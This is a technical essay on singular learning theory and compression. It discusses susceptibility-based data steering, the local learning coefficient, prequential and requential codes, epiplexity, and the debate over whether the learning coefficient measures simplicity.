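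They tested this on the second component in the 3-million-weight model, training four networks for each of four weightings. In the loss, tokens strongly associated with repeated sequences counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. Induction heads almost never formed with a weighting of zero, and they formed earlier and became stronger with higher weightings. Networks with ordinary weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while networks with a weighting of four often had three.

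Setting the weight to zero comes close to the control that Hoogland and colleagues' study lacked. But Wang and Murfet tracked the circuit with attention scores and susceptibilities instead of the LLC, so the question about the LLC's dip and rise remains open.

The intervention also had side effects. The network with ordinary weighting had the lowest loss on the original data, and removing the repeated sequences changed the network's responses to other patterns, including numbers and word endings. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the network once, while a simple rule that finds repeated sequences and changes their weight might have had much the same effect with almost no compute. The experiment therefore confirms that the component is related to the circuit, but it doesn't show that susceptibilities are needed to control the circuit.

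### Two rules with the same training accuracy

Wang and Murfet's second experiment is a harder test, because the data that would steer the network are less obvious. It uses a task from Li and colleagues (2025), in which a small transformer decides whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. For example, "(())" is correct and "())(" is not, although both have two opening and two closing brackets. The training set leaves out every wrongly nested sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network can therefore answer every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. The omitted sequences are the shifted data, and they show which rule the network has learned, because it will accept them if it only compares totals and reject them if it checks the nesting.

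At equal loss, the free energy formula favours the solution with the lower LLC, so Wang and Murfet reasoned that adding data that raises the LLC of the unwanted solution should favour the other one. They measured the susceptibility of the whole network to each of 1,024 training sequences, and compared the three networks that did best on the shifted data with the three that did worst. The largest differences suggested two kinds of sequence to add. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have numbers of opening and closing brackets that differ by two, and have a surplus of closing brackets for more of their length than a surplus of opening ones.

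They trained 100 networks on each version of the data. The accuracies are on the omitted sequences.

| Training data | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested sequences | 0.004 |
| More almost equal sequences | 0.497 |

With more almost nested sequences in the data, every network learned to compare totals. Adding almost equal sequences led more networks to check nesting, but many still did not. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to almost nested sequences being rarer. About 500 of every 100,000 random sequences are almost nested, compared with about 3,700 that are almost equal, so adding almost nested sequences changes the data more.

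The LLC estimates matched the theory in only one case. As intended, the almost nested sequences raised the LLC of networks that check nesting and barely affected the others. Wang and Murfet expected the almost equal sequences to raise the LLC of networks that compare totals, but the LLC fell in all the networks, and most in those that check nesting. This drop still favoured nesting, but not by the mechanism they had planned. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. In the almost nested dataset, for example, they replaced more than a third of the incorrect examples.

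A more ordinary explanation may also account for the steering. In an almost nested sequence, the order is correct until the last two brackets, so looking for early errors in the order doesn't help a network, and it has to use the final totals. According to Wang and Murfet's description of how they generated them, almost equal sequences all begin with a closing bracket, so a network can reject them at the first position by checking the order. A person might have chosen similar examples without measuring any susceptibilities. Still, the method picked them automatically from a small sample, which would be useful in tasks where the right examples are hard to guess.

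Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal loss. With 200,000 training sequences, log n is about 12.2, so an LLC difference of 10 amounts to 122 nats. A training loss difference of only 0.0006 nats per sequence would cancel it. That is roughly the difference between giving every correct answer a probability of 99.9% and giving it 99.96%. The Bayesian argument therefore requires measuring loss more precisely than accuracy. Wang and Murfet also acknowledge that applying this argument to gradient descent depends on a hypothesis.

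Even so, this is the most direct evidence so far that measurements on training data can help control behaviour on shifted data. The new training sequences were all of types allowed in the original training set, and the two rules give the same answers on them. However, Wang and Murfet needed the shifted data to identify networks that followed each rule. Susceptibilities helped them steer between two known behaviours, but did not reveal an unknown one in advance.

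### Physical systems

With data from a physical system, there is often a natural quantity to vary instead of the share of a second dataset. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* uses a grid of 16 × 16 sites, each occupied or empty. A transformer with 15 million weights learned to generate grids in which a connected cluster of occupied sites reaches from bottom to top. The quantity to vary is h, the probability that a site is occupied before the grids with such a cluster are selected. The training data covered values of h from 0.35 to 0.6.

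The overall susceptibility mostly showed how well the network had adapted to different values of h. The researchers then restricted it to the loss on critical sites, which must be occupied for a cluster to reach the top, given the sites the network has already seen. This restricted susceptibility was positive for every h they tested, which they took to mean that sparser grids make it easier to learn about connections. When they retrained the network to check this, it learned to generate tall clusters faster on data weighted towards low h and more slowly on data weighted towards high h. The size of the loss or its gradient indicated this result less clearly, although comparing gradients gave a partly similar pattern.

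The second system was a set of particles colliding in a box. It has no natural quantity to vary, so the researchers introduced one by multiplying the probability of each state x by exp(h·ψ(x)), where ψ is the total collision force. Raising h makes states with strong collisions more common. The formula becomes

χ = −Cov(φ, C), where C(w) is the covariance over the data between ψ(x) and the loss on x at weights w.

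Early in training, the susceptibility of the attention heads was positive, so more collisions would have raised their average excess loss. It became negative when the network's error on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network showed no such change.

In both systems, the researchers found a useful signal only after they used their knowledge of the physics or the network to restrict the measurement. The retraining experiment does test a prediction, but a physicist might have made the same prediction because sparse grids probably contain more forced sites. The researchers did not systematically vary the sampler's settings, and they rely on these successful predictions to support their estimates.

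### Reward models and the problem of scale

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) adapts susceptibilities to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Each training example is a prompt with one answer that people preferred and one they rejected, and the susceptibility measures how a component responds when that example gets more weight. The aim is to remove biases from the reward model by changing its training data. For instance, a reward model might learn to favour long answers because people often preferred them, even when length was not the reason.

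The paper cites a proof that the estimated susceptibility approaches the population value as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero. This justifies using the training loss in place of the population loss when there is enough data. The proof doesn't guarantee that SGLD draws the right samples, and it concerns a limit, whereas the language-model experiments used nβ between 3 and 30.

The method can run on large models, but it is expensive. Baker and colleagues report spending about $5,000 on one checkpoint of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, largely because each component needs its own samples. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied the LLC and related susceptibility methods to a reward model with 9 billion weights. But it also points out that nobody has separated the LLC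 estimate from the Fisher information, a standard measure of how strongly the predictions depend on each weight, or independently identified a mechanism in models of this size to test the results against. In the small language model, Baker and colleagues could compare their result with an induction circuit whose heads they already knew.

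## Description length: language models as compressors

Compression theory needs no sampler. Its basic quantity is the loss in bits, which researchers record during any ordinary training run.

### How a prediction becomes a code

A code gives each possible message its own string of bits. There are few short strings, so a good code uses them for the most likely messages. The ideal length for a message of probability p is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have an average length below the entropy of the source.

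Arithmetic coding comes within two bits of the ideal code length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the four-letter message AIXI. The model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the encoder narrows the interval from 0 to 1 down to 0 to 0.45. After A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the encoder keeps 60% of that interval, from 0.09 to 0.36. The last two letters narrow the interval to 0.322 to 0.341. The encoder then sends 0101010, just enough binary digits to specify a range inside that interval. The receiver, which has the same model, finds that the number lies between 0 and 0.45, decodes A, and repeats the process for the next letter.

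The width of the last interval is the product of the four probabilities, about 0.019. This corresponds to −log₂ 0.019 = 5.7 bits, and the code used 7. The overhead stays below two bits for a message of any length, apart from a tiny amount added by rounding, which *Information Capacity* (2025) also reports. The compressed size of a text is therefore the model's loss in bits per token times the number of tokens. With a loss of 3 bits per token, a million tokens take 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out that researchers can calculate this size without running an encoder.

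A compressor can also be turned into a language model. If adding a letter to a text makes the compressed version k bits longer, we can treat 2^(−k) as the probability of that letter. The text that Delétang and colleagues generated this way from the compressor gzip was gibberish.

### Kolmogorov complexity

These lengths don't include the model, which the receiver is assumed to have already. To count everything needed to reproduce a string x, theorists use its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and fewer than one in 1,000 has one that is at least 10 bits shorter.

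No program can compute this quantity for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That longer program would still be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity being above a billion. Running every short program to see what it prints doesn't work either, because some never stop and no general test can identify all of them.

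The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on x's complexity, but lower limits are much harder to prove. Gregory Chaitin showed that each formal system has a constant such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), this constant is often no more than a few thousand bits. So a trained network may have a short description even if nobody ever finds it.

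The complexity also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If the translator takes 100,000 bits, the change hardly matters for a text of a trillion bits, but it could change which of two models is simpler if their shortest descriptions take 50,000 and 80,000 bits. Sterkenburg and colleagues raised this kind of objection to explanations based on simplicity. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that asymptotically optimal codes exist for one type of transformer, but an asymptotic result doesn't determine which of two particular models is simpler.

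### Two-part codes

A two-part code sends a model first and then the data, encoded with that model. Suppose model A takes 2 million bits to describe and encodes text at 3.0 bits per token, while model B takes 10 million bits and encodes the same text at 2.5. B takes 8 million more bits to describe but uses half a bit less per token, so its total code is shorter once the text exceeds 16 million tokens.

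| Tokens | Total with A (million bits) | Total with B (million bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 12.5 |
| 16 million | 50 | 50 |
| 100 million | 302 | 260 |

The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that minimizes the combined length of the model's description and the data encoded with it. As in the free energy formula, more data justify a more complex model. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code whose extra length depends on the local learning coefficient.

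The number of bits needed to describe a model depends on how we encode it. A network with 100 million weights takes 1.6 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. Coding 100 million tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 1.56 billion bits if we give every token in the vocabulary equal probability. So even if the network predicted every token perfectly, a two-part code that stores the weights this way would be longer than the equal-probability code.

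### The prequential code

The prequential code avoids sending the weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. It works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed, so they start with identical weights.
2. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the untrained model, and the receiver decodes it.
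3. Both train their copies on that batch. Since they use the same procedure and the same data, their weights remain identical.
4. The sender encodes the next batch with the updated model, and they continue until the data run out.

The receiver gets the trained weights by repeating the training. The code length of each batch is the model's loss on it just before training on it. Adding up these code lengths gives the area under the online loss curve, which plots the loss on each new batch during a single pass through the data.

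Suppose the network with 100 million weights trains on 100 million tokens. Its loss averages 8 bits per token over the first million, 5 over the next 9 million and 4 over the last 90 million. The prequential code takes 8 + 45 + 360 = 413 million bits, about a quarter of what the weights alone would take.

At 3.8 bits per token, the final model would need 380 million bits to code the same tokens. The remaining 33 million bits are the area between the loss curve and the final loss. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference the regret and treats it as a penalty for the model's complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses it to estimate the model's description length. By this measure, a model is simple if the network learns it quickly. But nobody can rebuild the model from those 33 million bits alone, because decoding it requires the whole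 message.

### Codes for image labels

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares codes for deep networks on MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The receiver already has the images and needs only the labels. The table gives the total length of the encoded labels and model in thousands of bits.

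| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, no model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The two-part figures count only the weights. The variational code sends a probability distribution over weights, which describes each weight only as precisely as the data require. Blier and Ollivier expected it to do well because training directly minimizes its code length. But the prequential code was about a fifth as long on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10, and its networks also classified new images more accurately. Blier and Ollivier could not determine why the variational code did so badly.

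Large networks need extra bits early in the prequential code, when they have seen little data. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one network was encoding new labels in fewer bits than guessing would, but its total code length didn't fall below that of guessing until 5,000 images. Blier and Ollivier reduced the number of extra bits by switching between models as the data arrived.

They also used code length to reconsider the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. By a counting argument, the chance that any code saves more than 21 bits on 50,000 random labels is less than one in a million. A network that memorises the labels reaches near-zero training loss only by moving about 166,000 bits from the labels into its weights, so the total description is no shorter.

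This separates learning from memorising, but it doesn't explain why learning succeeds. The prequential code is short because the network predicts each new batch well after training on the earlier ones, and Blier and Ollivier attribute the code's efficiency to generalisation. Citing a short prequential code as the reason a network generalises is therefore close to circular. We would need an independent explanation of why this architecture and training procedure learn this kind of data so quickly.

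### Language models on text, images and speech

Delétang and colleagues tested language models on one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes, converted each piece into characters and used the model's predictions to encode it. The weights stayed fixed, so the model could adapt only by using what came earlier in the same piece. The models included Chinchilla 70B, which has 70 billion weights and was trained mainly on text, and a much smaller transformer trained only on Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

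| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million weights) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Small transformer, counting weights | 17.7 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting weights | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

Ignoring the weights, Chinchilla compressed the images better than PNG (58.5%) and the speech better than FLAC (30.9%), even though those formats were designed for such data. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%, but these don't match the paper's table. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so counting the weights makes the result 140 times the size of the original file.

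Whether to count the weights depends on the question. A program that contained the whole file could compress it to almost nothing if the program's size were not counted. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% rate may be partly due to memorization. If its weights are counted, it would need about 950 gigabytes of similar text to beat LZMA2 at these rates. Chinchilla 1B, with a billion weights and a rate of 11.3%, would need only about 17 gigabytes. On one gigabyte, the small transformer has the shortest total, weights included.

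Memorization is a less likely explanation for the compression of images and speech, which are unlike a language model's usual training data. Delétang and colleagues think it is possible but unlikely that some of these files had appeared as text on websites. They credit the model's ability to pick up patterns from context. The small transformer compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the image and speech files.

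### Cheaper descriptions since 2025

One recent approach applies Kolmogorov's definition literally by training a language model to write a short program that prints the data, so the receiver needs only the program. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), a trained model with 8 billion weights compressed synthetic sequences to 38% of their size, which was smaller than gzip made them. But all the models tested did poorly on real audio, even on sequences of just 64 numbers.

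In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) instead shorten the prequential code. They point out that most of its bits specify exactly which data the network saw, including details that no model could predict. A different random sample from the same source would have taught the network much the same things. So they have a student model propose its own training data, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which proposals to use. The sender and receiver can both generate the proposals from a shared random seed, so the message only has to identify the one the teacher chose.

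The ideal message length is KL(teacher‖student). Suppose the student gives "cat" a probability of 1/4 and "dog" 3/4, while the teacher gives each 1/2. Sending a particular token drawn from the teacher takes 1.21 bits on average. Sending only the choice among proposals takes 0.21 bits in the ideal case, because the message no longer has to encode the one bit of randomness in the teacher's draw. Each message also has a small overhead, which is negligible when the message covers a batch of a million tokens.

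With this code, language models take about 1 bit per weight when their size and amount of training data make the best use of a fixed amount of compute, while the best methods that store rounded weights need up to 4 bits. This fits Morris and colleagues' estimate that transformers can store about 3.6 bits per weight, since most models train on too little data to fill their capacity. Qiu and colleagues also found that, among models with equal loss, larger ones had shorter codes.

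The code describes the student, which only approximates the model trained on real data. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the code lengths without sending any models, since finding the right proposal could take an impractical number of attempts. The lengths are still valid because they follow from a theorem, but the method is more useful for measurement than for storage.

### Learning from context as compression

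A transformer with fixed weights can still learn from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, connected this to prequential coding through the usual training loss. The model predicts each item in a context from the items before it. If we treat the context as a small dataset and the transformer as the learning procedure, the summed loss is exactly the length of the dataset's prequential code. For example, when an induction head reliably copies a repeated sequence, the second copy adds almost nothing to the code length.

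Elmoznino and colleagues argue that training on this loss produces a learner that favors simple explanations of its context. To test this, they trained one transformer to predict the next example and another to predict an example it had already seen. Both had to compress the context into a short summary, so the second couldn't simply copy the answer. The two did equally well on new examples when contexts were long, but the next-example model did better when they were short, by a larger margin on harder tasks. In a polynomial task with 15 examples, the model trained to predict seen examples fitted overly complicated curves.

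The loss exactly equals the code length, but the preference for simplicity depends on the training tasks. The full code also has to describe the learner, and Elmoznino and colleagues handle this by training it on many tasks so that it can't specialise in one. A rule then has a short code if it resembles the rules the learner was trained on. For example, when Carroll and colleagues' networks specialised in a short list of rules, their codes for new rules became longer.

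Elmoznino and colleagues found other limits. In Mastermind, a game where the player works out a hidden code from partial hints, an ordinary network trained by gradient descent outperformed the in-context learner when given enough examples. GPT-4, prompted with the rules and some examples, did worse than a method that only counted how often each answer had occurred. The GPT-4 result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that minimising the average code length over the training data doesn't guarantee a short code on a new task.

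### Epiplexity

A total code length adds together the patterns in the data and the noise. Finzi and colleagues separate them for a learner with limited compute. They consider every program that can calculate the probability of the data, and generate samples, within T steps. They then choose the program P\* with the shortest expected two-part code:

P\* minimises |P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and X is the dataset. The length of P\* is the epiplexity, and the expected number of bits that remain is the time-bounded entropy.

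If models A and B from the earlier example were the only programs available, a dataset of 1 million tokens would have an epiplexity of 2 million bits and an entropy of 3 million. With 100 million tokens, B would give the shorter total description, so the epiplexity would be 10 million bits and the entropy 250 million. If B took longer than T steps to run, it would be ruled out, and A would be used at both sizes. A dataset's epiplexity therefore depends on its size and on how much compute the learner has.

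The limit on compute matters most for data that only look random. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a short seed into a long sequence, so the sequence has low Kolmogorov complexity. But if the generator is secure, no fast program can distinguish the sequence from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that such sequences have almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

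To estimate epiplexity, they train networks of different sizes and look for the shortest total description. They measure each network's description length either by requential coding or by the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. They say the area is not a rigorous measure, partly because it is the difference between two upper bounds and so need not be an upper bound itself. It is typically several times larger than the requential estimate, though the two usually rank datasets similarly.

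One test used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed rule. The networks had to predict the row after 48 updates. They learned the patterns from one rule almost at once, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. They could not predict the output of another, so entropy was high and epiplexity was near zero. With a third, rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high, although the rule is as short as the others.

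Rule 54 also shows how much the estimate depends on the search. Estimated epiplexity rose with compute for networks that predicted the final row directly. Past a certain amount of compute, a network that worked through the intermediate rows had a shorter total code, and the estimate dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this network had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. For natural text, nobody knows whether an untried kind of network would divide structure from noise differently.

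On real data, web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small images had the least, with more than 99% of their information being noise to the networks. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers so widely. For more direct evidence, they trained models on chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After further training, the two kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the position first were better at judging which side was ahead. This fits the idea that epiplexity measures structure that other tasks can reuse, but the support is thin because the experiment tested only two tasks in one game and found a clear difference on only one of them.

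### Which regularities?

Even a perfect separation of structure from noise gives only the amount of structure. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because the structures a model has learned may be irrelevant to that task. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* likewise describes its measure as one of predictive compression, not of the meaning of what a model has learned or how the model represents it.

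Suppose again that answers to addition problems make up one token in 100,000, and that a model without a method for addition gives each answer a probability of 1/1,000. A reliable method would save about 10 bits per answer. Over 100 million tokens, which include 1,000 answers, it would save 10,000 of model B's 260 million bits. If describing the method takes 50,000 bits, the shortest code would leave it out. Over a billion tokens, the method would save 100,000 bits, and the shortest code would include it.

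Another model could use the same 50,000 bits to encode the spelling of rare names and compress the data just as well. The two models would have equal description lengths and equal losses, even though only the first could add.

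## The learning coefficient as a code length, and whether it measures simplicity

Both the two-part code and the free energy formula balance misfit against a penalty for the model. In the formula, this penalty is about λ log n. In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues proved that the penalty is the length of a code, so λ measures how many bits it takes to describe what a network has learned, at least when n is very large. A low λ doesn't imply that a network has learned a simple rule, and researchers have argued about whether networks with a low λ usually have.

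### A code with an excess length of λ log n

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a network architecture, and the data are n independent items from a distribution q that the network can represent exactly. On average, the shortest code is the one based on q itself. The excess length of any other code is the number of extra nats it needs. According to the theorem, some two-part code has an excess length of

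λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where λ and m are the exponent and multiplicity from the volume law, and O(1) is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The construction has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance ε and a finite grid of distributions, such that everything the network can represent is within a KL divergence of ε from some grid point.
2. Give each grid point a code of length log(W/V), where W is the total volume of weight space and V is the volume of weights within ε of that point. Distributions that fill more of the weight space get shorter codes.
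3. Find the distribution that fits the data best, send the code of the nearest grid point, and encode the data with that grid point.
4. Make ε proportional to 1/n.

If the misfit is about 1/n on each of n items, encoding the data adds only a bounded excess to the code length. Encoding the model adds about −log V(1/n). By the volume law, this is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant.

A finer grid would be wasteful, because chance differences in the sample already put the best-fitting distribution about 1/n away from q. A coarser grid can shorten the code by a constant amount. If we write the excess as nε + λ log(1/ε), it is smallest at ε = λ/n. For λ = 50 and n = 100,000, the excess is 430 nats at ε = λ/n and 577 nats at ε = 1/n. Both choices agree with the theorem because the difference doesn't grow with n, but here it is a quarter of the larger figure.

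When the true output is noise around zero, the model that predicts a·b·x has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With a million items, the two main terms come to 4.3 nats, or about 6 bits. A regular model with two weights would need about 20 bits.

The free energy is the total length of a Bayesian learner's prequential code. By the theorem, a code that specifies one particular model can be as short, to within a bounded amount.

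Urdshals and colleagues assume that the items are independent and that no outcome has a probability below a fixed minimum. They call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language and suggest treating each full context window as one item. They also warn that the theory doesn't yet explain what a model gains from fine-tuning, or what it can do beyond compressing text.

The bounded remainder can also be very large, since it may grow with the number of weights. The estimates of λ for the Pythia models are in the hundreds. With λ = 500 and 100 million context windows, λ log n is about 13,300 bits, or less than 2 kilobytes. Qiu and colleagues' code took about 1 bit per weight, which is a billion bits for a model with a billion weights. Either the estimates are far too low, or λ log n is a small part of the description, or both.

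### From code length to bits per weight

To connect the theorem with practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues consider rounding every weight to a grid with spacing h. Rounding raises the loss by at most ε if the whole grid cell around the solution w\* lies inside the region where the excess loss is at most ε. They replace this requirement with a weaker one, that the volume of the cell is no larger than the volume of the region:

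h^d ≤ ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where d is the number of weights.

The number of levels per weight, n_q, is proportional to 1/h. At the coarsest spacing allowed, the number of bits per weight is therefore

log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A cell can have a smaller volume than the region and still stick out of it. For example, if the excess loss is w₁² and there are two weights between −1 and 1, the region at ε = 0.0001 is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long, with an area of 0.04. A square cell of the same area has sides of 0.2, so rounding could change w₁ by 0.1 and raise the loss to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. The formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, but w₁ needs 6.6 bits and w₂ needs none. The formula gives the right average, so it suits a compression method that uses bits only where they affect the loss, but not one that rounds every weight to the same grid.

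Uniform rounding probably gives a different relation. Suppose 2λ directions have the same curvature μ and all the others are flat. If the rounding errors are independent, they raise the loss by about 2λ · μh²/24 on average. Keeping this increase below ε requires a number of levels, n_q, proportional to √λ. So n_q still increases with λ, but neither n_q nor its logarithm does so linearly.

### Rounding the weights of Pythia

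Urdshals and colleagues compared the LLC estimates with compressibility in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable. For each checkpoint, they clipped the weights to a range, rounded them to evenly spaced values, and searched for the range that gave the lowest loss. They recorded the smallest n_q that kept the increase in loss below 0.5, a tolerance they chose because the loss curves bend there. Other tolerances gave similar results.

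They also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the models.

| Method | What they measured | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding with the best range | levels needed | rises, in a straight line over much of training |
| Rounding with the range set by the largest weight | levels needed | rises, with poorer linear fits |
| Factorising weight matrices | share of weights kept | mostly rises, but levels off late in the 6.9B model |
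| Noise proportional to each weight | noise tolerated | mostly falls, as expected |
| Noise of equal size on every weight | noise tolerated | more complicated |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | loss after retraining | curves too irregular to compare |

To factorise a matrix, they kept only its largest singular values and stored the result as a product of smaller matrices. This saved little space in the small models, whose weights are mostly in the token embeddings.

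For rounding with the best range, the linear fits account for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). However, they cover only selected checkpoints in each model, and the rounding method failed on the last checkpoint of two small models.

It is also unclear whether the straight line was fitted to n_q or to its logarithm. The formula predicts that log₂ n_q is linear in λ. In their results and figure captions, Urdshals and colleagues fit n_q itself and say the formula led them to expect a linear relationship, but their introduction refers to compressibility measured in bits. A high R² doesn't distinguish between the two unless n_q changes a lot. If n_q rose in an exact straight line and doubled over evenly spaced LLC values, a linear fit to its logarithm would still have an R² of 0.99. If n_q quadrupled, the R² would be 0.97.

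The predicted size of the effect is a bigger problem. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. For Pythia-14M, an LLC in the hundreds would mean a few hundred-thousandths of a bit per weight. The experiment increases n_q in steps of 2, and going from 10 levels to 12 adds 0.26 bits per weight. For the formula to predict that increase, λ would have to rise by about 3.7 million. So the experiment supports the claim that models with higher estimates are harder to compress, but it doesn't confirm the formula.

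Even that relation may arise simply because the LLC and n_q both rise steadily during training in most of these models, since any two quantities that grow smoothly with training would be strongly correlated. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting n_q against training steps gives similar curves. n_q could rise, for example, because the weights grow, and covering a wider range at the same spacing takes more levels. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changes in the size of the weights also complicate the results for equal-sized noise.

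Curvature could also produce the correlation. The experiment used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, so the ratio s is 0.1. In the earlier bowl example, each direction with curvature μ well below 10 then adds about sμ/2 to the LLC estimate. Rounding raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the same curvatures. Both measurements could therefore follow the trace of the Hessian without any change in degeneracy. A more informative experiment would compare models of the same size, trained for the same number of steps, whose estimated LLCs differ in ways the trace doesn't explain.

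A tolerance of 0.5 nats is also large. In Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model, the loss fell by only 0.40 nats during the whole stage in which the induction heads formed. A compressed model could lose an ability that lowers the loss by that much and still be within the tolerance.

### Skalse's polynomial

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that the theory can't explain why neural networks generalise, because a function with a low λ need not be simple. His example is a model with 15 weights that represents polynomials up to x⁴. Each coefficient is a product of separate weights: five for the constant term, four for x, three for x², two for x³ and one for x⁴. The only data point is (1, 1). Skalse says the constant function f(x) = 1 is the sensible guess, but f(x) = x⁴ has a lower λ because the weights can move in more directions without changing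 it.

Daniel Murfet replied in the comments that he wasn't sure which function had the lower λ. At the time, Skalse had assigned one weight to the constant and five to x⁴, and he swapped the numbers after another reader objected.

Murfet's doubt was justified. If the data come from enough values of x to determine all five coefficients, the excess loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Each coefficient has its own weights, so the coefficients' contributions to λ add up. Each contributes 1/2 whether or not its target is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the model. The polynomials differ only in their multiplicity m, to which each zero coefficient made from r weights adds r − 1. This gives m = 7 for f(x) = 1 and m = 11 for f(x) = x⁴. In the original order, these two values are swapped.

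If the only data point is (1, 1), λ is 1/2 and m is 1 for every polynomial that passes through it. This is because the loss is (f(1) − 1)², which rises from zero in exactly one direction near any perfect fit.

Skalse is still right that this model tends to favor poor solutions. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, a single weight has an average size of 1/2, while a product of five has an average size of 1/32. To reach f(1) = 1, a Bayesian learner will usually rely on the coefficients of x⁴ and x³, which can easily be large. This preference, which λ doesn't measure, comes from how the model maps weights to functions.

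A smaller model shows what Skalse intended to show. Let f(x) = a + (1 − b²)x². The model represents the zero function when a = 0 and b = 1 or −1. Near these points the loss rises quadratically in both a and b, so λ is 1. The model represents x² when a = b = 0. Near this point the loss grows like a² + b⁴, so λ is 3/4. By this measure, x² is simpler than the zero function. Murfet readily agreed that such models exist.

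### What the learning coefficient measures

Murfet replies that λ was never meant to measure a function's complexity independently of the model. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it measures how many more bits are needed to make a nearly correct setting of a particular model's weights more accurate. By the volume law, each halving of the allowed excess loss takes λ more bits. So λ can be higher for a function with a short program than for one with a long program.

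Skalse also says that the theory abstracts away from the prior and from the map from weights to functions. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the map. Skalse's example relies on λ depending on the map, since he chose an unusual map to get unusual values of λ. Watanabe's theorems hold for any map that meets their conditions, so we can't learn from them what is special about neural networks. That requires working out λ for neural networks and natural data.

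Murfet separates two questions. One is how a model with far more weights than data can generalise at all. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about the large-n limit, the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD, and some technical conditions. The other is why neural networks in particular do so well. He says that existing results are far from resolving it, but that the theory reduces it to a more specific problem. For a single setting of the weights drawn from the posterior, the expected loss is about

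L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the loss on individual items varies across the posterior. We can then ask why neural networks trained on natural data have low values of L₀, λ and ν.

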